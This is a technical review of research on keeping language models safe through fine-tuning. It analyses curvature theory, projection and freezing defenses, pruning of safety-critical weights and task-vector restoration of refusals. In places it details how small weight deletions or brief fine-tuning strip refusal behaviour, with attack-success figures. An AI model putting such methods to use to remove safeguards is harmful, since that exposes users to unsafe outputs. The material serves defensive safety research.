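GuardSpace, SaLoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA all try to limit how far an update moves in a small set of directions that matter for safety. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue that even if training starts out perpendicular to these directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path toward them. They therefore reject a simple geometric argument that such defenses should hardly be necessary because an update learned from unrelated data would almost miss the sensitive directions anyway. An earlier version of the theory, from February 2026, concluded that projection defenses offer only temporary protection. The mathematics supports the claim about bending much better than it supports that conclusion.

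### Why an unrelated update should do little harm

The vector $\Delta\theta$ is a flattened weight update with $n$ entries. If safety depends on 100 of the 16.8 million dimensions of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, those dimensions contain on average 0.0006% of a random update's squared norm.

To turn this into a loss of safety, the researchers score a model by the log-probability it gives to ideal, safe responses. They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal distribution exactly. Any change can then only make the score worse, so the slope at the starting point is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

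$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe responses, whereas AlignGuard-LoRA's formula used the loss on the new task. Moving a distance $\delta$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ increases the loss on safe responses by $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$. A random step of length $\eta$ increases it on average by $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2n}$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, and this increase is tiny when only a few eigenvalues are large.

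That prediction is wrong for real fine-tuning, as the results with Alpaca and Dolly showed. The paper attributes the error to two simplifying assumptions, that updates are random and that $F$ is constant. Real updates follow the structure of the task, and $F$ changes as the weights change.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss. The theory uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, in which the weights move with velocity $-g$. But $g$ changes along the way, and its matrix of derivatives, $\nabla g$, describes how. Starting from $\theta^*$, the path after training time $t$ is

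$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

with $g$ and $\nabla g$ both taken at the start. The first term is velocity times time, and the second is the effect of acceleration. If $P$ projects onto the $d$ most sensitive directions, the top eigenvectors of $F$, then $Pg$ can be zero while $P\,\nabla g\,g$ is not.

The Alignment Instability Condition combines three requirements at the starting point:

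1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. The first gradient nearly misses those directions: $\lVert Pg\rVert \leq \varepsilon$.
3. The acceleration does not miss them: $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\, g\rVert \geq \Gamma$ for some positive $\Gamma$.

Given these, the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, satisfies

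$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \;\geq\; \frac{\Gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - O(t^3)$$

The drift grows with the square of training time, and safety loss grows with the square of the drift. Safety loss should therefore grow with the fourth power of time, roughly as $\Gamma^2t^4/8$, so training for twice as long would multiply it by 16. If the first gradient did overlap with the sensitive directions, the drift would be proportional to $t$, and doubling the time would only quadruple the safety loss.

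### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, with

$$\text{task loss} = -x - \gamma xy, \qquad \text{safety loss} = \tfrac12\lambda y^2$$

and $\gamma = 0.1$, $\lambda = 100$. Only $y$ matters for safety. At the start the task gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step moves $x$ and leaves $y$ alone.

With a step size of 0.1, that step ends at $(0.1, 0)$. Because $x$ is no longer zero, increasing $y$ now slightly lowers the task loss through the product $xy$, and the second step moves $y$ to 0.001. Each later step increases $y$ by more because $x$ is larger. In the limit of small steps, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx \gamma t^2/2$. The safety loss is therefore about $50 \times 0.05^2 = 0.125$ at $t = 1$ and $50 \times 0.2^2 = 2.0$ at $t = 2$.

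All three requirements hold here. $F$ has eigenvalues 0 and 100, the first gradient has no $y$-component, and the acceleration is $(0, 0.1)$, which $F^{1/2}$ scales up to give $\Gamma = 1$. The argument shows that a one-time comparison of the first gradient with the safety subspace is not a sufficient check, since a developer who relied on it here would have found no overlap and might have approved the dataset.

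### What projection does to the drift

If the developer projects out the $y$-component of every step, the curvature remains but can't move the weights along $y$, so $y$ and the safety loss both stay at zero. Training freely and deleting $y$ once at the end also gives a safety loss of zero. Neither remedy sacrifices much task performance in this example, since holding $y$ at zero until $t = 2$ gives up less than 3% of the improvement on the task.

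The February version nonetheless describes null-space projection, as in Zhang and colleagues' GuardSpace, as a snapshot solution. According to its discussion of defenses, curvature inevitably bends the training path back into sensitive regions unless the projector is updated as those regions change. GuardSpace does compute its projector from a snapshot, but the projector is built into the update, so it acts throughout training. The theorems describe ordinary gradient flow without projection, so they can't establish that a projected path returns to the subspace.

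For a single layer, the algebra supports GuardSpace. If $v$ is the layer's input and $e$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output, the gradient with respect to the weights is $e v^{\top}$. The overlap between this gradient and an update is $e^{\top}\Delta W v$. GuardSpace's rule makes $\Delta W v = 0$ for every recorded input, so the overlap is zero for any $e$. The safety loss predicted from an $F$ computed on the same tokens would therefore be zero at both the start and the end of training.

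Depending on how the projection is implemented, the update can still leave the subspace. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also computes a projector once from harmful prompts, but multiplies the gradient by it at every step instead of building it into the update. This keeps the update in the subspace under plain gradient descent. But Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the step can leave the subspace even if the gradient was inside it.

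Peng and colleagues also give a more concrete reason why a fixed projector might go stale. To first order, and ignoring the layer's nonlinearity, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0$$

where $h_0$ is the original input and $\Delta h$ is the change in it. Null-space projection removes the second term only. Peng and colleagues treat $\Delta h$ as an independent source of harm, but on a fixed prompt a layer's input can change only if training has changed weights earlier in the network. If projectors covered all the trained matrices and worked perfectly, the recorded inputs would stay as they were. The danger is greater when the projector covers one matrix per layer, as theirs does, and training is free to change the others.

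### When the sensitive direction turns

A fixed projector does fail if the sensitive direction itself changes during training. A small change to the example makes this happen. Keep the task loss, but let safety depend on how far the weights are from a curve instead of a straight line:

$$\text{safety loss} = \tfrac12\lambda\left(y - \tfrac12\gamma x^2\right)^2$$

At the starting point nothing is different. $F$ still has eigenvalues 0 and 100, and $y$ is still the sensitive direction. As $x$ grows, the sensitive direction becomes $(-\gamma x, 1)$, which has turned by about 11 degrees when $x = 2$. Bending the curve the other way changes the minus sign to a plus. The safety losses at $t = 2$ are then:

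| Safety loss | No projection | $y$ removed at every step | Projector updated as the direction turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12\lambda(y - \tfrac12\gamma x^2)^2$ | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12\lambda(y + \tfrac12\gamma x^2)^2$ | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the task happens to pull the weights along the safe curve, and the fixed projector causes the damage by holding them on the old line. In the third row, the fixed projector removes three-quarters of the damage, but the rest still grows with the fourth power of time. A fixed projector can therefore be useless or only partly effective when the subspace turns, and the condition at the starting point doesn't determine which.

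The second row also exposes a gap in the proof of the fourth-power law. All three requirements hold in that row with $\Gamma = 1$, yet ordinary training does almost no harm. The proof approximates safety loss with a quadratic formula whose error is of order $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3$. Because $\Delta\theta$ grows in proportion to $t$, the proof subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a term of order $t^4$. The theorem covers only early training, when $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$. The law holds in the original example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic.

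An appendix to the February version allows the sensitive subspace to rotate. It assumes that $F$ changes smoothly and derives an upper limit on the rotation, which depends on how far the weights have moved and on the gap between the sensitive eigenvalues and the rest. It then requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation, a condition that the second row does not meet. The proof treats rotation as an error that might weaken the drift. The claim about null-space defenses, however, requires the subspace to rotate enough to defeat a fixed projector, which an upper limit on rotation cannot establish. In June, Turbal and colleagues more carefully describe sufficient conditions under which static first-order protection "can fail".

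### Whether safety geometry moves in real models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, give the most direct evidence that $F$ does not stay fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, which lowered the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix by a factor of about 100 in most layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained to answer science questions, the equivalent increase for those questions was about 1.2-fold.

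These numbers measure how sharp the most sensitive direction is, not whether it has rotated. They may also be a symptom of lost refusal. Guo and colleagues compute the matrix from gradients of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, which are smaller when the model is more confident in that refusal. Their 100 test prompts came from the refusal training set, where the model would have been especially confident.

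Other work suggests that the safety-relevant subspace is fairly stable. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss landscape for harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. *LSSF*, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, constructs a low-rank safety projection to re-align models after fine-tuning, which would make little sense if the relevant subspace had moved far. In activation space, *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) defines a direction that points back toward the model's behavior before alignment. Blocking movement along it for 100 steps cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, a substantial reduction for a single direction, though much of the harm remains unexplained.

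A fixed projector can also fail because it had the wrong subspace from the start. *AsFT* anchors training to the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, because changes perpendicular to this difference were observed to damage safety quickly, while changes along it mostly do not. In the curvature theory, movement perpendicular to its subspace is harmless. As with Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, both can be right only if their subspaces differ, and a developer who confused the two would protect the wrong part of the update. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that any subspace separates safety from useful behavior.

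### How well the conditions fit language models

The theory makes the strong assumption that the chat model matches an ideal distribution of safe responses, which no real model does. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption, that safety loss is at least the value given by the quadratic formula, up to a cubic error. The results also require smooth functions, very small steps and a short enough training time. They give a lower limit on the damage only when the condition holds, so a dataset that fails the condition may still damage safety.

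The researchers checked the first requirement, that $F$ has only a few large eigenvalues. They computed gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful answers. To keep $F$ to a manageable size, they treated each weight matrix separately and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves lengths and angles. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer and matrix type.

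Part of that result was unavoidable. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero. The steep fall among the first 100 is informative, but it has to be compared with results for text unrelated to safety. Guo and colleagues make this comparison using 100 examples of each kind. For refusals, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety looks more concentrated on this measure, but refusals also resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do, and similar target texts tend to produce similar gradients.

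The second requirement, that the first gradient have almost no component along the sensitive directions, is more doubtful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the gradients for safety and for new tasks often point in opposing directions. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, the change in activations had a cosine of 0.43 with the reversion direction after a single update and 0.65 by step 20. An activation direction isn't a Fisher eigenvector, but this doesn't look much like a path that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and bends toward them later.

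Even a small initial overlap can cause most of the early drift. If the first step in the two-parameter example moved $y$ by 1% as much as $x$, the drift would be about $0.01t + 0.05t^2$, and the linear term would be larger until $t = 0.2$. Fast early damage is therefore easier to explain by overlap than by curvature, since damage from curvature grows as $t^4$, which is much smaller at small $t$ than the $t^2$ growth from overlap.

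*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) offers a theory in which overlap alone causes spillover. If a model is trained with squared error on a few examples, and every direction available for fitting them also affects its outputs elsewhere, those outputs must change too. The change grows with the overlap and the size of the intended edit, and keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't prevent it. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and the paper tests it on linear and simple nonlinear models, not language models. This overlap theory gives projection a clearer role than the curvature theory does, because removing the overlap removes the reason for the spillover.

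The best evidence that something beyond overlap weakens safety comes from Guo and colleagues, who picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients looked least harmful. Training on them still raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6% to 53% with one selection method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for random examples. Curvature could explain this, but so could leftover overlap, since even the least harmful gradients in Alpaca may overlap with safety-relevant directions. These runs also changed the model far more than the small changes the theory covers. Full fine-tuning on 100 random examples cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%.

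Deciding between the two explanations would mean measuring the third requirement, the acceleration into the sensitive directions. The researchers consider this too computationally demanding for language models at present. They instead measured how much the finished update overlaps with $F$. This overlap tracked harm fairly well under full fine-tuning but not under LoRA. A finished update can overlap with $F$ because its path curved toward the sensitive directions or because it headed toward them from the first step.

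## Experiments that prune, freeze or perturb safety-critical weights

The curvature and overlap explanations both attribute lost refusals to movement in a small part of weight space. To test whether safety depends on such a part, researchers have deleted weights, frozen them during training, or pushed them in chosen directions, and then counted refusals. The deletion experiments suggest that refusal depends on at most a few percent of a model's weights, but the freezing experiments show that protecting those weights is not enough to preserve it.

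### Deleting weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave each weight in two Llama-2 chat models one score for safety and another for general usefulness. The safety data paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals. The usefulness data were ordinary instructions and answers. Their main score is

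$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

averaged over the examples. It estimates how much the loss $L$ on those responses would change if the weight became zero. A weight counts as safety-critical if it ranks high for safety but not for usefulness.

A second method scores directions instead of single weights. For each dataset, Wei and colleagues take the layer's outputs and find the directions along which they are largest, much as SaLoRA does. This gives a projector $\Pi^s$ for refusals and $\Pi^u$ for ordinary answers, and the part of the layer to delete is

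$$(I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s W$$

The first projection keeps what the layer contributes to refusals, and the second removes whatever ordinary answers also use.

Without that separation, the experiment would show little. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusal, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tasks from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tasks have two possible answers and three have four. The model had therefore lost its ability to do the tasks as well as its ability to refuse.

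With the separation, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. The 50% threshold is lenient, since a model at that level has lost about 40% of its margin over guessing. Deleting directions gave a cleaner result. In one case, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions per matrix raised attack success to 71% under normal use and left accuracy at 58%.

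Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, confirmed the finding with a different method and a smaller region. They define a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix, and call it a safety neuron if switching it off noticeably changes the layer's output for every harmful query in a collection. They switched off the safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, and in a separate run switched off the same number chosen at random.

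| Model | Attack success before | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

Average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K fell by no more than three points in any of the models. The random control matches the number of neurons but not their influence, and most random neurons probably have little effect on any prompt. A stricter control would use neurons that matter equally for harmless queries. Still, the small loss of accuracy makes it unlikely that the safety neurons are simply the most important ones in the model.

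A component can carry information about harm without being critical to safety. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat carried enough information to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But at the same level of model accuracy, pruning the best of these heads damaged safety less than pruning the separated weights.

### Freezing weights

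Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing safety-critical weights preserves refusal when Llama-2-7B-Chat is fine-tuned on small samples of Alpaca. Training on 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94%. Freezing the 48% of weights ranked most important for safety left the rate at 94%, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where the largest freeze cut the rate from 53% to 23%.

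A toy model shows how this fits with the deletion results. Suppose a model refuses whenever

$$3h - c > 0$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and $c$ is 1 for any instruction. A harmful instruction scores 2, so the model refuses it, and a harmless one scores −1, so the model answers. Changing the 3 to zero makes the harmful instruction score −1 as well. Refusal disappears and harmless instructions are unaffected, which is what the deletion experiments found.

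If we freeze the weight on $h$ at 3 and train the model on examples of following instructions, training can still raise the weight on $c$ from 1 to 4, and the harmful instruction again scores −1. The model needs the weight on $h$ to refuse, but changing other weights can also stop it from refusing.

The score has the same limitation because it ranks weights by the damage from deleting them, while fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than deleting them. A weight that is currently zero has $I_{ij} = 0$ however strongly the loss depends on it, because setting it to zero changes nothing, but fine-tuning can still move it.

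Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, used a score without that flaw. They trained Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, then replaced $W_{ij}$ in the formula with the amount the weight had moved. To check the score, they copied only the top 20% of changed weights into the original model. For Qwen-2, this raised the rate of harmful answers in English from 0% to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% for the fully trained model.

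They then froze those 20% and repeated the training. A different set of weights now caused the damage, and copying its top 20% into the original model gave a rate of 30.5%. The second set did as much harm as the first, which is more informative than the lack of overlap between them, since freezing the first set guaranteed that. Freezing didn't prevent the harm even though this defender knew which weights the attack would change, which no real defender would know.

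Other work is more favorable to freezing. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing a few consecutive middle layers that it identifies as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes such methods as maintaining baseline safety effectively but limiting how well a model can adapt. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) also found partial protection. The harm score fell from 54 to 34 when they froze 10% of a Llama-2 model's weights, and to 18 when they froze 50%.

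SN-Tune, a method from Zhao and colleagues, trains only the safety neurons, on 50 examples of refusals, and freezes everything else. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* mistakenly lists it among methods that freeze safety weights. SN-Tune lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5% to 2.0%. *NeST* (2026) develops the same idea by grouping similar safety neurons and learning one shared update for each group.

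SN-Tune makes a model safer before fine-tuning, but the gain may not last. After later training on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 41% without SN-Tune and 38% with it. A variant that trains only the safety neurons not also needed for ordinary text reduced the rate to 26%, with almost no effect on math accuracy. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding rates were 79%, 72% and 41%.

| Study | What stays fixed | Later training | How the study measures harm | Result |
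|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Up to 67% of weights, ranked by safety score | 10 to 100 Alpaca examples | Missing refusal phrases | 94% falls to 89% with 100 examples |
| Poppi and colleagues | The 20% of weights that mattered most in an earlier attack | 100 harmful examples | Two judge models that must agree | New weights do as much harm as the old ones |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nothing, after earlier safety training of selected neurons | GSM8K | Keywords | 41% falls to 26% for Llama-2 |

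These studies differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell from their results which region is best to protect. The freezing experiments also need a control that freezes an equal share of randomly chosen weights. Freezing half of a model's weights restricts what it can learn whichever half is frozen, and without that control we can't tell how much the choice of weights matters.

### Whether the regions are stable

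If safety is located in a particular set of weights, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same set. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for four published methods of locating safety regions. They used each method to look for a safety region with each of ten datasets, then divided the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

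| Method | Overlap of safety regions | Overlap after removing weights also important for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score used by Wei and colleagues | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Their second score, based on activations | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Safety layers | None located | None located |

The fourth method, which is used to locate safety inside LoRA matrices, scored 0.39 on Llama-3-8B but 0.01 on Mistral-7B. The safety layers had the worst result, because Li and colleagues couldn't locate them in any of the four models they tried.

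They conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist or that current methods can't find it. But overlap among all ten sets is a strict measure. If each region has the same size and the score is 0.30, the part common to all ten could be anything from about a third to four-fifths of each region, depending on how the remaining weights are spread. The low scores are therefore compatible with a sizable shared core plus other weights that change from region to region. They do show that the region found with one dataset can't be treated as the model's safety region. The drop in the last column also casts doubt on deletion results that depend on separating safety from usefulness.

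The methods also give conflicting results on whether languages share safety parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for different languages typically overlap by less than 30%, and concluded that each language has its own. Poppi and colleagues found overlaps of 50% to 99% and concluded that safety information is shared. Part of this difference comes from how Poppi and colleagues score weights. They multiply the gradients for every language by the same weight changes, so a weight that changed a lot tends to score highly in all of them. Even scores computed from harmless data gave overlaps of 36% to 53%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

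Safety can also move to other weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually deleted the known safety neurons from four models while training what remained to prefer safe responses, so any refusals eventually had to come from other parts of the network. The resulting models largely withstood attacks that delete safety neurons, even when the attacker deleted three times as many neurons as before. Removing the refusal direction from their activations was also much less effective. Safety therefore seems to be concentrated in a few weights because of how developers train models, and they can change this. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not study fine-tuning attacks, so whether more distributed safety survives fine-tuning is still an open question.

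### The safety basin

Perturbation experiments move all the weights at once. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models and measured attack success on 80 harmful prompts. Each model stayed about as safe as before until the change reached a certain size, then abruptly lost its safety. The researchers call the safe region a "safety basin". General ability declined gradually, and the unsafe models still wrote fluent text.

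A basin can exist even though ten training examples can undo refusal. Random changes to the weights almost entirely miss any small set of sensitive directions, but fine-tuning doesn't move them in a random direction.

Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of harmful fine-tuning, and they describe this training as dragging the model out of the basin. The two kinds of plot use different scales. In the random plots, a step of 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its own norm. In the fine-tuning plots, a step of 1 is the whole distance from the original model to the tuned one. The plots show that both routes lead to unsafe models, but they don't show how much farther a model can move at random than along the path of harmful training before becoming unsafe.

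They also measured the basin with a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random changes of up to half of each layer's norm. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. Consistent with its higher score, Llama-2 was slightly safer after fine-tuning on harmful data. But on the full set of 520 prompts, the attack success rate after ten harmful examples was 85% for Llama-2 and 89% for Vicuna, and after 100 it was 95% and 97%. Two models with such similar results are weak evidence that VISAGE predicts safety after fine-tuning. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones made far more difference, keeping Llama-2's rate at 0.2% on the same prompts.

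*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. From this basin, it tries to derive a guaranteed lower limit on safety that depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model. However, the noise moves the weights in random directions, while fine-tuning moves them in chosen ones.

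The limit is very strict because it has to cover the worst possible direction. The standard bound for Gaussian noise guarantees an average score above 0.5 only if the whole model moves by less than 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.0038. The noise moves the model by about 260, because it adds up over more than seven billion weights. A single full-size step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 would move it by about 0.9, far beyond the guaranteed distance, so safety under random noise guarantees almost nothing about safety after fine-tuning.

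### Along and across the alignment direction

*AsFT* compares how far a model's weights can move along an alignment direction $d$ and along a harmful direction before safety fails. The alignment direction is the same weight difference as $V$ in Safe LoRA, and the harmful direction comes from training on harmful data.

| Model | Tolerated step along alignment | Tolerated step along harmful training | Ratio |
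|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

It's not clear whether the steps are the same length. *AsFT* scales directions to length one when it introduces the safety landscape, but the formula for the tolerated step uses the unscaled symbol. If the directions were unscaled, the real gap is probably larger, since a few hundred harmful examples should move a model much less than its original alignment training did.

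A bigger problem is that *AsFT* describes the whole space perpendicular to $d$ as dangerous but measures only one direction in it, obtained by training the model to be harmful. Almost any random direction is also nearly perpendicular to $d$, and Peng and colleagues had shown that models tolerate large random changes. The table supports the narrower claim that the harmful-training direction is dangerous. A claim about perpendicular directions in general would require measuring how large a step the model tolerates along random perpendicular directions of the same length.

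*AsFT* does use random directions for a different comparison. The cosine between the harmful direction and $d$ was about 0.0006 on average, while random directions gave 0.0085. *AsFT* takes this to mean that harmful updates avoid the alignment direction more than chance would predict. But for random vectors with $n$ entries, the expected size of the cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

which is about 0.0002 for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and smaller still for a whole model. By that standard the harmful direction is closer to $d$ than chance, and the random baseline is at least 40 times too large. The six random values also agree to within about 0.1%, which is hard to square with independent draws.

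The defense adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I - C)\Delta W\rVert^2, \qquad C = d\,(d^{\top}d)^{-1}d^{\top}$$

This is Safe LoRA's exact formula, and $d$ can again be read in two ways. If $d$ is a square, invertible matrix, $C$ is the identity and the penalty is always zero. If $d$ is one long vector, a cosine of 0.0006 means that only about 0.00004% of a harmful update's squared norm lies along it. The penalty then applies to nearly the entire update and acts as a general pull toward the original weights.

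With 1,000 examples of news classification, a tenth of them harmful, the penalty cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left task accuracy at 84.3%. Penalizing movement along $d$ did not have this effect at any strength. *AsFT* treats this contrast as evidence that the direction matters, but under the vector reading the second penalty affects almost none of the update, so it would also fail for a random direction.

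Closeness to the original weights may not fully explain the improvement. Lisa, an earlier defense that also limits how far the weights drift, left 16.8% of answers unsafe in the same test, though the comparison doesn't control for update size. A variant of *AsFT* for models without a public base version may be better evidence. It uses harmful data to find a harmful direction and steers training away from it, which lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% across five dataset sizes. If that direction is a single vector, the variant leaves most of the update unconstrained, so it would be hard to attribute the improvement to a smaller update alone.

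## Experiments that add and subtract task vectors

Freezing and projection both restrict what fine-tuning can change. A developer can also fine-tune without restrictions and then add a second weight change that restores refusals. Researchers usually get this second change by training a copy of the model to be harmful and reversing the sign of the resulting weight change.

### Arithmetic on weights

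The method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They flatten all of a model's weights into one long vector $\theta$ and define a task vector as the difference that training on one task makes:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{start}}$$

One can then add it, at any scale $\gamma$, to any model with the same architecture:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \gamma\tau$$

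Adding the task vector to $\theta_{\text{start}}$ with a scale of 1 reproduces the trained model, a scale of 0.5 moves the weights halfway there, and a negative scale moves them in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues choose the scale by testing on held-out data.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" first trained a copy of it on abusive online comments, which made the copy more toxic. It then subtracted the task vector, the change in weights from that training, from the original model. It scored 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity and measured each version's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

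| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The last row shows that a change of this size doesn't always lower toxicity. This is a weak control, though, because models tolerate large random changes, as the safety basin experiments showed. A matching experiment on image classifiers is a fairer comparison. In the largest model, subtracting task vectors cut average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while random vectors cut it only to 60.9%. Both lowered accuracy on an unrelated task from 75.5% to 72.9%, so the task vectors' much larger effect was specific to the targeted tasks.

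Vectors for different image tasks had cosines of mostly 0.01 to 0.06, and Ilharco and colleagues suggest that this is why one can add several with little interference. But in models with around 100 million weights, two random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.0001, so the task vectors overlap much more than chance predicts. (Overlap between the subspaces of different tasks is a separate measurement.)

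Task vectors saved early in training already pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one. This is some evidence against a theory in which curvature bends the training path, although a bend into a few sensitive directions would hardly change the cosine similarity computed over all the weights.

### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use task arithmetic to repair a model after fine-tuning. Their method, RESTA, rests on the assumption that fine-tuning adds a useful task vector and also subtracts some amount $\lambda$ of a safety vector $\delta$:

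$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - \lambda\delta$$

Adding $\gamma\delta$ then gives

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\delta$$

The damage cancels when $\gamma = \lambda$. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so one has to find a good $\gamma$ by trial.

Suppose one axis measures task progress and another measures safety. Suppose also that fine-tuning moved the model by $(2, -1)$ and that the safety vector is $(-0.5, 2)$, so adding the safety vector slightly reduces task progress.

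| Scale $\gamma$ | Task | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | +1.0 |

A scale of 0.5 restores the original level of safety but removes an eighth of the progress on the task. A scale of 1 removes a quarter of the progress and raises safety above its original level, which in a real model might mean refusing harmless requests. If the safety vector were $(0, 2)$, with no task component, adding it would not reduce progress on the task at any scale.

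The weight difference between a chat model and its base reflects helpfulness as well as safety, so Bhardwaj and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. The danger direction that Wang and colleagues tracked during training is the same kind of vector with the opposite sign.

The RESTA experiments used models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets covering general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and math. The safety vector's scale was 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to four sets of harmful questions, and the table gives the average share of harmful answers.

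| Questions | Original model | LoRA, before and after RESTA | Full fine-tuning, before and after RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% → 13.2% | 22.2% → 4.7% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% → 5.9% | 10.6% → 1.5% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% → 10.3% | 12.0% → 2.6% |
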